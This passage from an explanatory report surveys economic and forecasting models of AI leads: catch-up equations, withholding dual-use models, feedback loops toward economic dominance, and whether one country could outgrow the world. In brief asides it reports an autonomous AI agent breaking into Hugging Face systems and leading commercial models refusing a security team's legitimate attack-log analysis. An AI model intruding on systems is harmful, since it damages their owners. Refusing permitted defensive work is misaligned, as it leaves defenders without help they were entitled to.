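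These speeds are assumptions. Gan takes the 18 months from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and chooses the tenfold acceleration. Accelerating research makes each month of lag matter more, but it need not add months to the lag, because a follower's research also speeds up as its own AI improves.

### A model of catching up

Gan combines these forces in one equation. With *F* for the leader's capability and *B* for the follower's, the follower's progress per month is

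*own research* + *δ* × (*F* − *B*).

In this model, a follower advances through its own research and by learning from the leader. Its own research grows with its compute and the quality of its AI. Learning from the leader closes a fixed fraction *δ* of the capability gap each month, so diffusion is fast when the gap is large and stops when the two are level.

Gan measures the distance between leader and follower by catch-up time, as well as by the capability gap (*F* − *B* here) and the calendar lag. Catch-up time is how long the follower would take to draw level if the leader stopped improving.

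It is tempting to assume that a follower six months behind would need six months to reach a leader that stopped. In Gan's model it needs longer, because the help from diffusion fades. Suppose the gap is 100 units and *δ* is 10.6 per cent, the value in Gan's calibration. Diffusion closes about 10.6 units in the first month, but when only 10 units are left it closes about one, and the follower has to cover most of the remaining distance by itself. If its own research proceeds at a constant speed *a* and the gap is *G* when the leader stops, the catch-up time is

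*T* = (1/*δ*) × ln(1 + *δG*/*a*).

The ratio *δG*/*a* compares the follower's progress from diffusion with its progress from its own research. The calibration uses the AI Futures Project's figures of a six-month lag and a twelve-month catch-up time to derive the speeds that would produce them. With those speeds, 81 per cent of the follower's initial progress comes from diffusion in the full model, where research accelerates.

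That figure follows from the lag and catch-up time that the calibration assumes, so it is not empirical support for the security agencies. With the same catch-up time, the simpler constant-speed formula gives 94 per cent for a four-month lag, 80 per cent for six months and 58 per cent for eight. Nobody has seen a leader stop for a year, so these figures can't be checked directly.

The follower's own research effort is easier to compare with real-world figures. In Gan's model, the follower does as much research as it could with 1.7 per cent of the leader's compute, whereas a sixteenfold compute disadvantage would leave it with about 6 per cent. In a variant closer to that figure, with the same six-month lag but more research by the follower and less diffusion, the catch-up time at the start is 9.1 months instead of 12. A follower with no diffusion but half the leader's compute would take six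 months, the same as its lag. For a given lag, then, a follower that relies less on the leader catches up sooner.

A leader that keeps advancing is in a much stronger position than one that stops. If its steady speed *v* is at least the follower's own research speed *a*, the follower never overtakes it, and the gap settles towards (*v* − *a*)/*δ*. In the calibrated model, the leader can stay ahead using under 1 per cent of its compute for research, compared with 50 per cent at full speed, but it would then have almost no margin. This agrees with Epoch's point that copying alone cannot take a laboratory past the frontier.

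Gan also tests ways to lengthen the catch-up time. Halving the rate of diffusion, a stand-in for better secrecy, raises it from 12 months to 14.9. Cutting the follower's research speed by a quarter, a stand-in for chip controls, raises it to 13.5, and halving the growth of the follower's research capacity raises it to 13.3. Because the cuts differ in size and Gan does not model their cost, these results cannot show which policy is better value.

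In Gan's model, if both countries agree to pause, their capability gap stays fixed but both keep installing chips, so the longer the pause lasted, the less time a follower that secretly resumed would need to catch up. The catch-up time falls from 12 months at the start to 8.6 after a year and 5.7 after two. In Gan's main example, the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs more than the agreement is worth to the two countries after about 19 months, but that date depends on invented payoffs and monitoring costs.

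One weakness of the equation is that it adds diffusion to research, so a follower with no chips would still close a tenth of the gap every month. In practice, a follower needs compute to use what it learns, so a chip shortage probably slows diffusion too. A very large gap might also make learning harder, whereas in the model it makes learning faster.

### What a constant lag amounts to

A lag in months is easier to interpret as a ratio. If some measure of AI doubles every *d* months and the follower is *L* months behind on the same curve, the leader's value is 2^(*L*/*d*) times the follower's.

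| Lag | Doubling every 12 months | Every 6 months | Every 4 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.7 |
| 6 months | 1.4 | 2.0 | 2.8 |
| 12 months | 2.0 | 4.0 | 8.0 |

With a six-month lag, the leader's level is about 1.4 times the follower's when doubling takes a year and about 2.8 times when it takes four months. To keep that ratio constant as progress speeds up, the follower would have to shorten its lag.

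The ratio is a poor guide to usefulness. Suppose we measure a system by the length of the tasks it can usually complete, in hours of skilled human work. When the leader's system manages 40 hours, the follower's manages 28 in the slow case and 14 in the fast one. A customer with ten-hour tasks can use either system and has no reason to pay 2.8 times as much for the leader's. A customer with 30-hour tasks can rely only on the leader's. If the lag holds, the follower's system will also manage 40 hours six months later, which is enough for this customer's tasks.

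For any fixed task, the follower's disadvantage lasts only as long as the lag. It can persist when the task gets harder as the leader improves. For example, software that would have stopped last winter's cyberattacks is little help to a defender facing this month's. The formula works only for measures that grow by doubling. On an index that rises by a steady number of points a year, such as Epoch's, a constant lag means a constant difference in points.

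### Who has to wait when a model is withheld

Secrecy delays some followers more than others. Commey models a laboratory with a dual-use AI model (one useful for both attack and defence) and asks who loses time if the laboratory withholds it. Sophisticated adversaries, such as a state agency or a criminal organisation, may be able to steal the weights, distil the model, buy access through intermediaries or use a foreign equivalent. Many defenders, such as the volunteers who maintain open-source software, have fewer options, and opportunistic attackers have almost none.

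In Commey's model, withholding an AI system gives adversaries an advantage in access whenever they find adequate substitutes faster than defenders do. Each group waits a random time for a substitute, and its chance of finding one in the next month is the same however long it has already waited. In the illustrative baseline, the average wait is 1.05 years for sophisticated adversaries and 1.43 years for defenders, so a year after the decision to withhold, the adversaries have a 61 per cent chance of having a substitute and the defenders have a 50 per cent chance.

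Releasing a model's weights gives opportunistic attackers nearly the full benefit of the model, since they would be unlikely to find a substitute, and nobody can recall the copies. Release may still be the right decision. Commey compares four policies (controlled access, early access for selected defenders, open weights with safeguards, and open weights with almost none) across 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Open weights with safeguards come out best in 44 per cent of them and controlled access in 18 per cent. Controlled access rises to 32 per cent when Commey widens the range of assumptions, so these shares depend on the assumptions tested and are not probabilities that a policy is right.

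Much depends on what counts as a substitute. In Commey's baseline, an actor either has an adequate substitute or doesn't, each group finds its own independently, and an open-weight release is usable at once. Kimi K3 fits these assumptions badly. Moonshot released its weights on 27 July 2026, eleven days after announcing it, and anyone could then download them. Most actors' chances of having a substitute therefore jumped at the same time, whereas in the baseline actors find substitutes one by one at a steady rate. But only those with access to 64 suitable chips, or to a host that had them, could run Kimi K3.

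This supports Commey's suspicion that well-equipped adversaries get substitutes sooner than small defenders. But it weakens the case for open release as a remedy, because those defenders can still need time after a release before they can use the model. If both groups need time to put the published model to use, Commey finds that immediate release with safeguards beats giving selected defenders a head start only if defenders put it to use faster than sophisticated adversaries.

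A less capable model can also be an adequate substitute, or even the better choice for a particular task. In July 2026, an autonomous AI agent broke into some of the systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The company's security team had more than 17,000 recorded events to analyse, but the leading commercial models refused the work because the records contained real attack commands. The team finished the analysis with GLM-5.2, a weaker open-weight model that did not refuse the work and that the team ran on its own machines.

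## When does a temporary lead become lasting economic dominance?

In Gan's model of catching up, a leader with more compute can stay ahead indefinitely, but if both sides do research at a steady speed, the gap settles at a fixed size. A lead becomes lasting dominance only if something keeps widening the gap. Sytsma's RAND report *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026) models how ordinary economic forces, such as investment and learning from use, could widen it.

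Sytsma calls lasting economic dominance a "decisive economic advantage". The term covers gaps in both productivity and income, and it applies only if no policy available to the follower can restore the balance in time to matter. It depends on the direction of change, so a country ten times richer than its rival has no such advantage if the gap is closing. A bloc with a decisive economic advantage has the resources to dominate others, but whether it does so depends on politics, deterrence and choice, which the model leaves out.

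### The model

The model has two blocs, each of which can be one country or several, and it tracks the gaps between them. Each gap is the natural logarithm of the leader's level divided by the follower's. A gap of 0 means that the two are level, 0.7 that the leader has about twice as much, 1.6 five times as much and 4.6 a hundred times as much. The gaps are:

- *y*, income per head;
- *x*, technology, meaning how productive labour is, whether human or AI;
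- *z*, deployment, meaning how far each economy has added AI labour to its human labour;
- *h*, the hardware available to run AI;
- *k*, other capital per head, such as buildings and machines.

Sytsma assumes that AI can do any job a person can, so human and AI labour simply add up. A standard production function then gives the income gap:

*y* = *α* × *k* + (1 − *α*) × (*x* + *z*)

Here *α* is capital's share of income, which Sytsma sets at 0.3. If investors respond quickly to higher productivity, both *k* and the income gap rise to *x* + *z*. If they respond slowly, *k* closes only 7 to 12 per cent of its distance from *y* each year. For example, a leader whose technology and deployment gaps add up to 1 starts with twice the follower's income and approaches 2.7 times the follower's income over several decades.

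Three equations describe how the other gaps change each year:

change in *x* = *φ* + *λx* × *x* + *β* × (the smaller of *z* and *h*)

change in *z* = *ξ* + *ρ* × *x* + *λz* × *z* − *τ* × (the excess of *z* over *h*, if any)

change in *h* = *ψ* + *μ* × *y* + *λh* × *h*

| Symbol | Meaning | Range in the simulations |
|---|---|---|
| *φ*, *ξ*, *ψ* | The leader's head start in technology, deployment and hardware, which lasts 3 to 24 months and then fades | 0 to 1 each |
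| *λx* | Effect of the technology gap on its own growth (negative if the follower catches up, positive if a lead speeds up the leader's progress) | −0.30 to 0.50 |
| *λz* | The same for deployment | −0.36 to −0.09 |
| *λh* | The same for hardware | −0.37 to −0.10 |
| *β* | Learning from use, by which deployment improves technology | 0 to 1 |
| *ρ* | Effect of better technology on deployment | 0 to 1 |
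| *μ* | Effect of higher income on investment in hardware | 0.003 to 0.1 |
| *τ* | How strongly a hardware shortage holds back deployment | 0.1 to 0.9 |

Some of these ranges have a historical basis. Sytsma derives the fastest decay of a technology lead from studies of how quickly research loses its value, the decay of a deployment lead from the spread of smartphones, and the decay of a hardware lead from the time it takes to build chip factories and data centres. The top value of *μ* represents something like a wartime mobilisation. *β* and *ρ* have no precedent, so Sytsma tests values ranging from no effect to a very strong one.

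In the model, an AI worker can also be up to 16 times as productive as a human worker, because it could work about four times the hours and be up to four times as efficient. This multiplier is part of the definition of *z* but does not appear in the equations for how the gaps change. Whether the blocs diverge therefore depends on the gaps between them and on the feedback, not directly on whether AI is human-level or superhuman.

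### When a gap feeds itself

Once the head start has faded, and as long as hardware is plentiful, technology and deployment affect only each other:

change in *x* = *λx* × *x* + *β* × *z*

change in *z* = *ρ* × *x* + *λz* × *z*

Suppose that *λx* and *λz* are both negative, so that each gap would close if the other were zero. A technology gap still pushes deployment up. The deployment gap stops moving when this push equals its own decay, at *z* = *ρx* / (−*λz*). Substituting this into the technology equation gives

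change in *x* = (*λx* + *βρ* / (−*λz*)) × *x*

The technology gap grows if the bracket is positive, which means

*βρ* > *λx* × *λz*

The left side is the strength of the loop, which Sytsma calls a flywheel, in which better technology leads to more deployment and more deployment leads to better technology. The right side is the strength of the forces that close the gaps. The flywheel can make a lead grow even if technology spreads to the follower and AI does not speed up AI research.

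If both gaps decay at the same rate *λ*, they eventually grow or shrink at a rate of *λ* + √(*βρ*) a year. In Sytsma's "scaling wall" case, where AI progress runs into limits, *λ* is −0.25, *β* is 0.05 and *ρ* is 0.1. The rate is about −0.18, so each gap halves in about four years. Because the gaps are logarithms, a fourfold lead shrinks to a twofold one in that time.

In the "flywheel" case, *λ* is −0.2 while *β* and *ρ* are both 0.9, which gives a rate of +0.7. The gap then doubles every year, so a twofold lead becomes fourfold after one year and sixteenfold after two.

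The flywheel cannot keep up this pace, because the leader runs short of hardware. With these values, reinvested income supports a hardware gap only about a fifth as large as the deployment gap. In the model, hardware becomes scarce as soon as *z* exceeds *h*, and from then on the leader can learn only from the AI it has the hardware to run. If other capital adjusts quickly, the condition for the gap to grow becomes

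*βμ* > *λx* × (*λh* + *μ*)

Reinvestment (*μ*) replaces the direct effect of technology on deployment (*ρ*). The leader uses its income to buy hardware, which runs more AI. Using more AI improves the technology, and better technology raises income. With slow capital, the formula is longer, but the loop is the same.

Sytsma gives values for two more cases, a "stable gap" and an "intelligence explosion". The equations imply the following growth rates for the four cases when other capital adjusts quickly:

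| Case | Hardware plentiful | Hardware scarce |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling wall | −0.18 | −0.22 |
| Stable gap | +0.13 | −0.02 |
| Flywheel | +0.70 | +0.15 |
| Intelligence explosion | +0.14 | +0.20 |

Scarce hardware slows the flywheel to less than a quarter of its speed, but the lead still grows. At a rate of 0.15, a twofold lead takes about 12 years to become a hundredfold one. In the stable-gap case, scarcity makes the lead shrink very slowly instead of growing, with a half-life of about 30 years. The intelligence explosion is faster with scarce hardware only because Sytsma gives that case a reinvestment effect of 0.15, which is higher than any value in the simulations.

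In the model, an intelligence explosion means that *λx* is positive, so a technology lead speeds up the leader's own progress. This makes the right side of the flywheel condition negative, so even a weak link between technology and deployment satisfies the condition.

A chip shortage holds the leader back, but in Sytsma's model it can also protect the leader, who has more income to spend on new capacity. Sytsma's blog summary of the report, also called *Decisive Economic Advantage*, applies this to DeepSeek's R1. Efficient training let a Chinese company come close to the American frontier, but it did not close the gap in deployment or infrastructure. The United States still has far more AI compute than China, so a shortage could help it keep its economic lead even if Chinese models stayed only months behind.

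### What the simulations found

Since nobody knows the true values, Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with values drawn at random from the ranges above. The runs covered four lengths of head start and both speeds of capital adjustment, with 500 runs for each combination. In every run the leader began with an advantage in technology, deployment and hardware.

The blocs converged in about 20 to 24 per cent of runs. In between 39 and 62 per cent, the income gap reached a hundredfold by year 20, Sytsma's threshold for an extreme outcome. If the two blocs start level, the leader must grow about 26 percentage points a year faster for two decades to open a gap that large.

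A longer head start had little effect on how many runs converged, but it made the hundredfold gap more common. This is because, in the equations, a head start changes the size of the gap but not the rate at which it grows or shrinks. Slow capital adjustment mostly delayed the extreme outcomes.

Of the 2,024 runs that reached the hundredfold mark, an intelligence explosion occurred in 1,942, or 96 per cent. Reinvestment in hardware drove another 80, and the flywheel alone drove two. Sytsma explains the last figure by the narrow conditions that a pure flywheel needs. Hardware rarely keeps pace with deployment for long enough, although the condition *βρ* > *λx* × *λz* is easy to meet and about 86 per cent of draws with a negative *λx* should satisfy it.

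The median time to a hundredfold gap also differed between the routes, at about 10 years with an intelligence explosion and about 14.5 years without one. Some runs with an explosion took only three years.

### What the follower can do about it

Sytsma then repeated the runs that had reached a hundredfold gap, but let the follower intervene when its income fell to a fifth of the leader's. One policy, full-stack denial, slows the leader's research and hardware investment, for example by restricting supplies of advanced chips. At medium strength, it cuts *β* and *μ* by a fifth, raises *τ* by two-fifths, and lowers *λx* by 0.04 and *λh* by 0.02.

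The other policy, ecosystem containment, limits the spread of the leader's AI to other markets through technical standards, procurement rules and similar measures. It cuts *ρ* by a fifth and *β* by a tenth, and lowers *λz* by 0.02. The changes are half as large in the weak versions and one and a half times as large in the strong versions.

The table gives the percentage of runs in which each policy kept the gap below a hundredfold until year 20.

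| Route and policy | Weak | Medium | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence explosion, denial | 3.0 | 6.2 | 11.5 |
| Intelligence explosion, containment | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| No intelligence explosion, denial | 30.1 | 67.5 | 92.8 |
| No intelligence explosion, containment | 9.6 | 14.5 | 19.3 |

When strong denial failed to prevent the hundredfold gap, it delayed the gap by an average of 1.3 years in runs with an intelligence explosion and 6.9 years in runs without one. The results without an intelligence explosion come from only about 80 runs. Sytsma's explanation for the difference is that most of the policy changes weaken deployment and hardware, which feed the gap in the slower routes, whereas an intelligence explosion starts in research.

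The size of the intervention also matters. Strong denial lowers *λx* by only 0.06, while the positive values in the simulations go up to 0.50. Such a cut would turn only about one in eight of those positive values negative, and those runs diverge most slowly anyway. The results therefore show that a small reduction in self-reinforcing research does little. Sytsma did not test a policy that halves the effect, and whether anyone could carry out such a policy is a separate question.

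Sytsma also concludes that the timing of an intervention may matter more than its strength. This fits the runs with an intelligence explosion fairly well, since strong denial prevented the hundredfold gap about 25 per cent of the time when the follower acted early. In the runs without an intelligence explosion, strength seems to matter more, because strong denial worked almost as well when it began at a fivefold gap as when it began earlier.

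The blog summary says acting early helps because the feedback is weaker when the gap is small. In these equations, though, the rate of feedback does not depend on the size of the gap, and acting early helps mainly because it leaves more time. At a steady growth rate, a fivefold gap grows to a hundredfold in little more than half the time a twofold gap takes.

A follower might have trouble carrying out the denial policy. It is much poorer than the leader by then, and it can restrict the leader's hardware only if it controls something the leader's suppliers need. With America's chip controls, by contrast, the leader restricts the follower.

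### How much the ranges decide

The share of simulated runs that diverge depends heavily on the range for *λx*, so it is not the probability that AI will produce economic dominance. Sytsma draws *λx* evenly between −0.30 and 0.50, which makes it positive in 62.5 per cent of draws, and with the other ranges unchanged, all of those runs diverge. On average, 79 per cent of runs diverged, and runs with a negative *λx* accounted for only about 16 of those 79 percentage points.

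The results differ sharply depending on the sign of *λx*. About 2,500 of the 4,000 draws should have a positive value, and 1,942 of those runs, roughly 78 per cent, reached the hundredfold gap. Of the approximately 1,500 runs with a negative value, only 82 did, about 5 per cent. If Sytsma had stopped the range at zero, more than half of the runs would have converged. The simulations thus support the claim that extreme economic dominance is likely if a technology lead reinforces itself, and uncommon but possible if it does not.

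The upper limit of 0.50 is also questionable. Sytsma starts from Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson's estimate that software progress is equivalent to doubling compute every six months, or about 1.4 a year in natural logarithms. Automated research might make that progress four times as fast. Sytsma assumes that half of software progress matters for the economy and that a quarter of the speed-up stays with the leader, which gives 0.25 × 0.5 × (4 − 1) × 1.4, or about 0.53.

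This calculation gives the amount the leader adds to its technology gap each year. But *λx* multiplies the existing gap, so a value of 0.5 adds 0.5 a year when the gap is 1 and 2 a year when it is 4. From a starting gap of 0.5, technology alone would produce a hundredfold lead in about 4.4 years if the gap grew in proportion to its size, compared with 7.7 years if the leader added a constant 0.53 a year. Proportional growth would be right if a bigger lead also produced a bigger speed-up, but Sytsma's calculation does not show that it does.

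The word "decisive" also covers some mild outcomes. On average, 28 per cent of the runs diverged but did not reach the hundredfold mark, and in these the leader was only about 1.3 times as rich as the follower after 20 years. These runs count as decisive because the system is mathematically unstable. Such a small gap does not seem to fit Sytsma's verbal definition, which requires that the follower's policies can no longer restore the balance.

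The hundredfold gap is in income per head, so the gap in total output also depends on population. If the follower has four times as many people as the leader, the leader's total output is 25 times larger. That is still an enormous gap, but when the gap per head is smaller, population could determine which bloc has more to spend on chips. For example, a leader with twice the follower's income per head but a quarter of its population has an economy half the size.

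### Does AI progress already sustain itself?

Evidence about the sign of *λx* would be more useful than a wide range of possible values. If two blocs have the same inputs and learn nothing from each other, the one with better technology pulls away only if better AI makes its technology grow faster. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) study a closely related condition called self-sustaining acceleration, which holds when AI can speed up AI progress without any growth in human labour, compute or other outside inputs.

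Their test multiplies three effects: that of research effort on algorithms, that of algorithms on AI capability, and that of AI capability on research effort. If the product is greater than 1, progress speeds itself up. They take the first effect to be about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. Making algorithms 2.7 times as efficient (one natural-log unit) adds about 6.5 points to a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index. For the product to reach 1, each point must therefore raise research productivity by 1/6.5, or about 15 per cent.

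Cunningham and colleagues use reports of how much AI helps engineers to estimate that each point has raised research productivity by about 9 per cent since coding agents appeared. The loop would then be about 60 per cent as strong as it needs to be. Because diffusion also helps the follower, *λx* would probably be negative today. They add that the effect has been growing, so they do not rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

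Their calculation is rough, and a different input can reverse the result. One estimate they list puts algorithmic progress at tenfold a year instead of threefold. With the same growth in research inputs, that would lower the threshold to about 7 per cent, which the estimated 9 per cent already exceeds. Better data from the laboratories on research spending and algorithmic progress would help settle whether the estimate is above the threshold.

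Even if the loop became strong enough, it might not stay that way. AI may improve some parts of model training much faster than others, and the slower parts then limit overall progress. Some improvements also have a ceiling, since software that uses half of a chip's capacity can at most double its efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues expect such bottlenecks to produce growth spurts that fade. Sytsma, however, holds *λx* constant for 20 years.

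They also distinguish the narrow abilities that improve AI research from the broad ones that raise economic output. An AI could become extraordinarily good at making training cheaper without becoming much better at running a hospital or building a house. In Sytsma's model, better technology immediately makes all labour more productive, so an intelligence explosion in AI research would also sharply raise economic output. If research abilities instead improve much faster than broad ones, the leader could be far ahead in capability but only modestly ahead in income.

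The reinvestment route has more visible support. Cunningham and colleagues consider it self-evident that better AI already helps individual companies grow and buy more chips. But they note that AI companies fund most of their spending with outside investment rather than revenue. The hardware a company can buy in the future therefore depends less on its current income. A follower with good prospects might raise more money than its current income would justify, and a leader might have to cut back if its investors lost confidence.

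### A gap can widen and then stop

An income gap can also grow for years even if the leader's advantage does not speed up its growth. *The Staggering Welfare Consequences of Catch-Up Growth After AI* (2026), published by the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, models rich and poor countries that automate along the same path, with the poor countries ten years behind. In the central scenario, the rich countries take 15 years to automate fully, and their growth rises to about 18 per cent a year.

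As with a constant calendar lag in AI capability, the gap widens because growth speeds up. An economy growing at 18 per cent a year expands about fivefold in a decade, so the income gap becomes about five times as large.

Whether the gap lasts depends on growth after automation. If growth stays high everywhere, the gap remains about five times its original size. If the boost fades in the rich countries first, the poor countries grow faster for a while and the gap closes again. The gap could also close because poor countries copy ideas cheaply, or widen rapidly if growth in the rich countries keeps accelerating.

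Sytsma's follower intervenes when the income gap reaches fivefold. If the two blocs had started level, a fixed ten-year lag could produce a gap of exactly that size, which would then stay constant. A government that looked only at income could not tell whether it faced a decisive economic advantage or a delay in adoption. It would also need to know whether the lag in years was growing, and whether the leader's extra income was speeding up its hardware investment or research.

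However, assuming a constant lag may be too optimistic. Coefficient Giving quotes Rasmus Andersen's comment that many countries never completed earlier industrial revolutions and that AI may automate the low-wage work through which others caught up. It accepts that weak infrastructure, conflict or poor institutions could leave some countries permanently less automated. Their gap with the leader would then outlast the transition, but for reasons largely unrelated to Sytsma's loops.

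### Faster catch-up, more actors and trade

Sytsma's equations are linear, so a given set of feedback values has the same effect whether the leader is twice or a hundred times as rich. Sytsma notes that catch-up might instead get faster as the gap widens, because the follower has more to copy. In that case, fewer sets of feedback values would produce divergence, and any gap that did grow would level off at a very large but finite size. For example, if the gap's growth rate started at 0.15 a year and fell by 0.05 for each unit of the gap, the gap would settle at 3, which is a twentyfold lead.

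The speed of diffusion matters even without this change. Gan's calibrated rate of diffusion is about 1.27 a year, while the fastest decay Sytsma allows for a technology lead is 0.30 a year. If *λx* were −1.27 in the flywheel case, the gap would still grow while hardware was plentiful but would shrink once hardware became scarce. Gan's figure comes from an assumed scenario and applies to a different scale of capability, so it cannot replace Sytsma's. But it suggests that Sytsma's range may leave out the fast copying that has been common in AI.

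The model also simplifies the hardware shortage, which begins when the leader's deployment lead exceeds its hardware lead. A real shortage depends on how much hardware each bloc has and needs. Two blocs could have equal amounts of spare hardware, and the model would still constrain the leader as soon as it deployed more AI than the follower. Sytsma also treats chips, data centres and electricity as one quantity, although a bloc with many chips may lack the power to run them.

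The same bloc may not lead in everything. Sytsma's simulations never give the follower an initial advantage, but the blog version of *Decisive Economic Advantage* suggests that China's ability to build infrastructure and deploy technology on a large scale could give it an advantage even without frontier models. The outcome would then depend on whether American research or Chinese deployment produced the stronger feedback.

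The model includes only two blocs, so it leaves out customers like C. If C rents from A, its payments help A buy hardware, and its use of the system may give A data to improve it. Both effects strengthen the loops that keep B behind. If C divides its business between A and B, B gets some of the money and data too. Third countries may also form alliances or buy from the follower to keep a second supplier in business.

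Trade between the leader and the follower could narrow the income gap without narrowing the technology gap. If the leader sells AI services to the follower, the follower can use better AI than it could build, though it may then have less reason to develop its own. Coefficient Giving doubts that trade alone would let poor countries catch up, because a leader that has automated physical production can make most goods more cheaply at home. It expects demand to grow mainly for poor countries' minerals, energy and tourism. Sytsma's simulation doesn't explicitly include trade in goods or services, so its income gaps don't reflect these effects of trade.

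## Could the leader outgrow everyone else combined?

In Sytsma's model, the leader only has to pull away from one rival. To dominate the world economy, it would have to outproduce all other countries combined, while they trade with each other and copy its products. Tom Davidson of Forethought examines whether the country that leads in AI could do this in *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). If so, it might gain Bostrom's decisive strategic advantage without attacking anyone or breaking any international norm. Davidson calls his conclusions speculative and leaves aside the possibility that other countries would use force to stop the leader.

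### Growth that keeps speeding up

Davidson starts from recent economic history, in which countries have doubled their output roughly every 30 years. When two countries grow at the same steady rate, their relative size stays the same, so if the American economy is eight times as large as the British one today, it will still be eight times as large in a century.

His next premise is that AGI would end this steady growth if it automates physical as well as mental work. A country today cannot quickly turn extra income into extra workers. With AGI, it could spend that income on robots and on chips to run AI, which would produce more income to spend on both. Growth would then be superexponential, meaning the growth rate would keep rising.

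The last premise is that a country's growth rate depends on the size of its own economy, so that a larger economy grows faster. Davidson illustrates this with the equation

*Y*(*t*) = *Y*0 / (1 − *k* × *Y*0 × *t*)

where *Y*0 is output at the start, *t* is the number of years since then and *k* is the strength of the feedback. The growth rate at any moment is *k* times current output. Suppose that *k* is 0.01 and that two economies start at sizes 2 and 1.

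| Year | Larger economy | Its yearly growth rate | Smaller economy | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2% | 1 | 2 |
| 25 | 4 | 4% | 1.33 | 3 |
| 40 | 10 | 10% | 1.67 | 6 |
| 49 | 100 | 100% | 1.96 | 51 |

The equation gives the larger economy infinite output in year 50, so it must stop holding before then. Davidson expects growth to stop eventually at the limits of technology. His argument depends on how large the gap becomes before growth stops.

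The smaller economy takes 50 years to reach the larger one's starting size, and it stays 50 years behind on the same curve. As with AI capability, a constant lag in time produces a growing gap in size. Davidson gives a more realistic example, in which one country's output is 50 per cent larger than another's and both grow at 3 per cent, so the larger country is about 14 years ahead. If growth speeds up until output doubles every two years, those 14 years amount to seven doublings, and the leader's output is 128 times the other's.

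The equation uses the same *k* for both economies, so it does not include a lead in AI. Such a lead helps a country outgrow others only if it first makes that country's economy larger.

### Why the leader needs more than half of world output

Countries that trade extensively grow more like a single economy, so the leader has to compete with its rivals' combined output. The United States produces about 25 per cent of world output. If the other 75 per cent belonged to three isolated economies of equal size, all four would grow at the same rate. If those three traded with each other, their combined economy would start three times as large as that of the United States. With *k* at 0.01, it would be 21 times as large after 30 years.

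This is why Davidson raises the threshold to more than half of world output. A country above that level could stop trading and still outgrow everyone else. It might not need to stop, because the others would know it could and might therefore accept terms of trade that keep it ahead. A country with a quarter of world output lacks this bargaining power because its share would shrink if trade ended.

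Davidson thinks the leading AI country could plausibly come to produce more than half of world output. Britain's share rose from about 1 to 8 per cent between 1500 and 1900. If American output grew eightfold relative to everyone else's, the American share would rise from 25 to about 73 per cent. The comparison is loose, because Britain's rise took four centuries and left its share far below half.

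An alliance could outproduce the rest of the world sooner than the leader could alone. By Davidson's rounded figures, the United States, the European Union, Japan, Britain, Canada and Australia together already produce about 50.5 per cent of world output, though losing any one member would take the bloc below half.

Other models project a much smaller share for the leader. *The Global Demographic Transition and Its Impact on Economic Power* (Benzell, Kotlikoff and Ye, 2026) considers a case in which automation raises capital's share of income ten times faster than in recent years. Even then, it projects that the United States will produce only 25.3 per cent of world output in 2100, and China 16.9 per cent. The paper calls this lasting American hegemony, but the US share is only about half of what Davidson's argument requires.

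A country that produced half the world's output would still not be self-sufficient. Advanced chips, for example, depend on machines from the Dutch company ASML. Davidson imagines that a sudden end to trade might cut every country's output to a third, in which case the leader would keep its majority. He also expects the loss to be brief, because an economy that doubles every year or every week would soon recover. He considers a gradual withdrawal from trade more likely than a sudden one.

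The losses might not be equal, though. If a leader with 60 per cent of world output fell to a third of its former size and the others fell only to two-thirds of theirs, its share would drop to 43 per cent. Recovery could also be slow. In Davidson's equation, an economy that shrinks to a third of its size also grows at a third of its former rate. Recovery would take 20 years if the economy was growing at 10 per cent before the break, and two years if it was growing at 100 per cent. The leader would therefore have to wait until growth was extremely fast before cutting itself off, unless it could rebuild the missing industries much faster than its whole economy grows.

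### Copying, and the risk of a second split

Davidson finds it harder to answer the objection that other countries would copy the leader's technology. Japan and China grew much faster than the United States for long periods of the twentieth century, partly because adopting an existing technology is easier than inventing one. He thinks copying will probably continue after AGI, because customers can distil an AI they rent and engineers can take apart any robot they buy.

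He also expects AI companies to do much of their business abroad, because most of the world's factories and workers are outside the leading country. In his example, American AI tells workers in a German factory how to build better robots. Those robots then build more robots in Germany, and German engineers can study all of them. How the American and German companies would share the profit depends on how many AI companies compete for the work.

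To outgrow the rest of the world combined, the leader would have to deliberately stop its technology from spreading, since its companies have no reason to. When an American company sells advanced technology to a German one, both benefit, and Germany also learns something about how the technology works. This lowers America's future share of world output, but the seller doesn't bear that loss. The government would therefore have to forbid sales that make the country richer. American output would be lower than with open trade, at least at first, but America's share of the world total would be higher.

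Forethought's essay describes two situations in which a government might do this. In the first, a small group has seized power and uses obedient AI to run the state and much of the economy. Such a group might want dominance and be able to enforce the bans. In the second, the United States and its allies shut out authoritarian countries for ideological or security reasons, as they have begun to do with chips. A bloc led by China could do the same. Davidson doubts that the United States would otherwise make the effort, because American companies compete with each other and many Americans would object to impoverishing other democracies.

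Members of a winning bloc could also be outgrown later by some of their own partners. Imagine 100 people with equal shares of world output, 51 of whom form a bloc and outgrow the other 49. Then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the remaining 25, and after seven rounds only two people would be left in the leading bloc. Anyone who foresaw this might refuse to join the first bloc.

Davidson replies that people sometimes take such risks, as coup plotters do, and that AI might help bloc members make binding promises not to split. He finds two other replies more convincing. A shared ideology such as democracy might hold the bloc together, and if the bloc is a single country, its government can prevent a breakaway. An alliance has no government above it to do this, so it is the bloc most likely to split. It is also the bloc best placed to start the process, because only an alliance already has half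 of world output.

### Unclaimed resources in space

A country could also outgrow the others by taking resources that nobody owns yet. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that captured most of the rest would have vastly more energy than everyone else combined.

It is unclear whether a country with 60 per cent of world output could take much more than 60 per cent of these resources. Being first might bring a large advantage, but other countries would have good reason to resist if they expected to end up powerless. Davidson suggests that the leader might reassure them by credibly promising to respect their sovereignty, and he leaves the question open.

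Space resources could make an economic lead permanent, even if every country took them only in proportion to its output. Suppose better technology has raised the leader's share of world output to 90 per cent. Once the leader reaches the limits of technology, its growth stops and the others can catch up technologically. But if it has already taken 90 per cent of the solar system's resources by then, the others will not become as rich, even with equal technology.

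### A company, a small country and a head start of months

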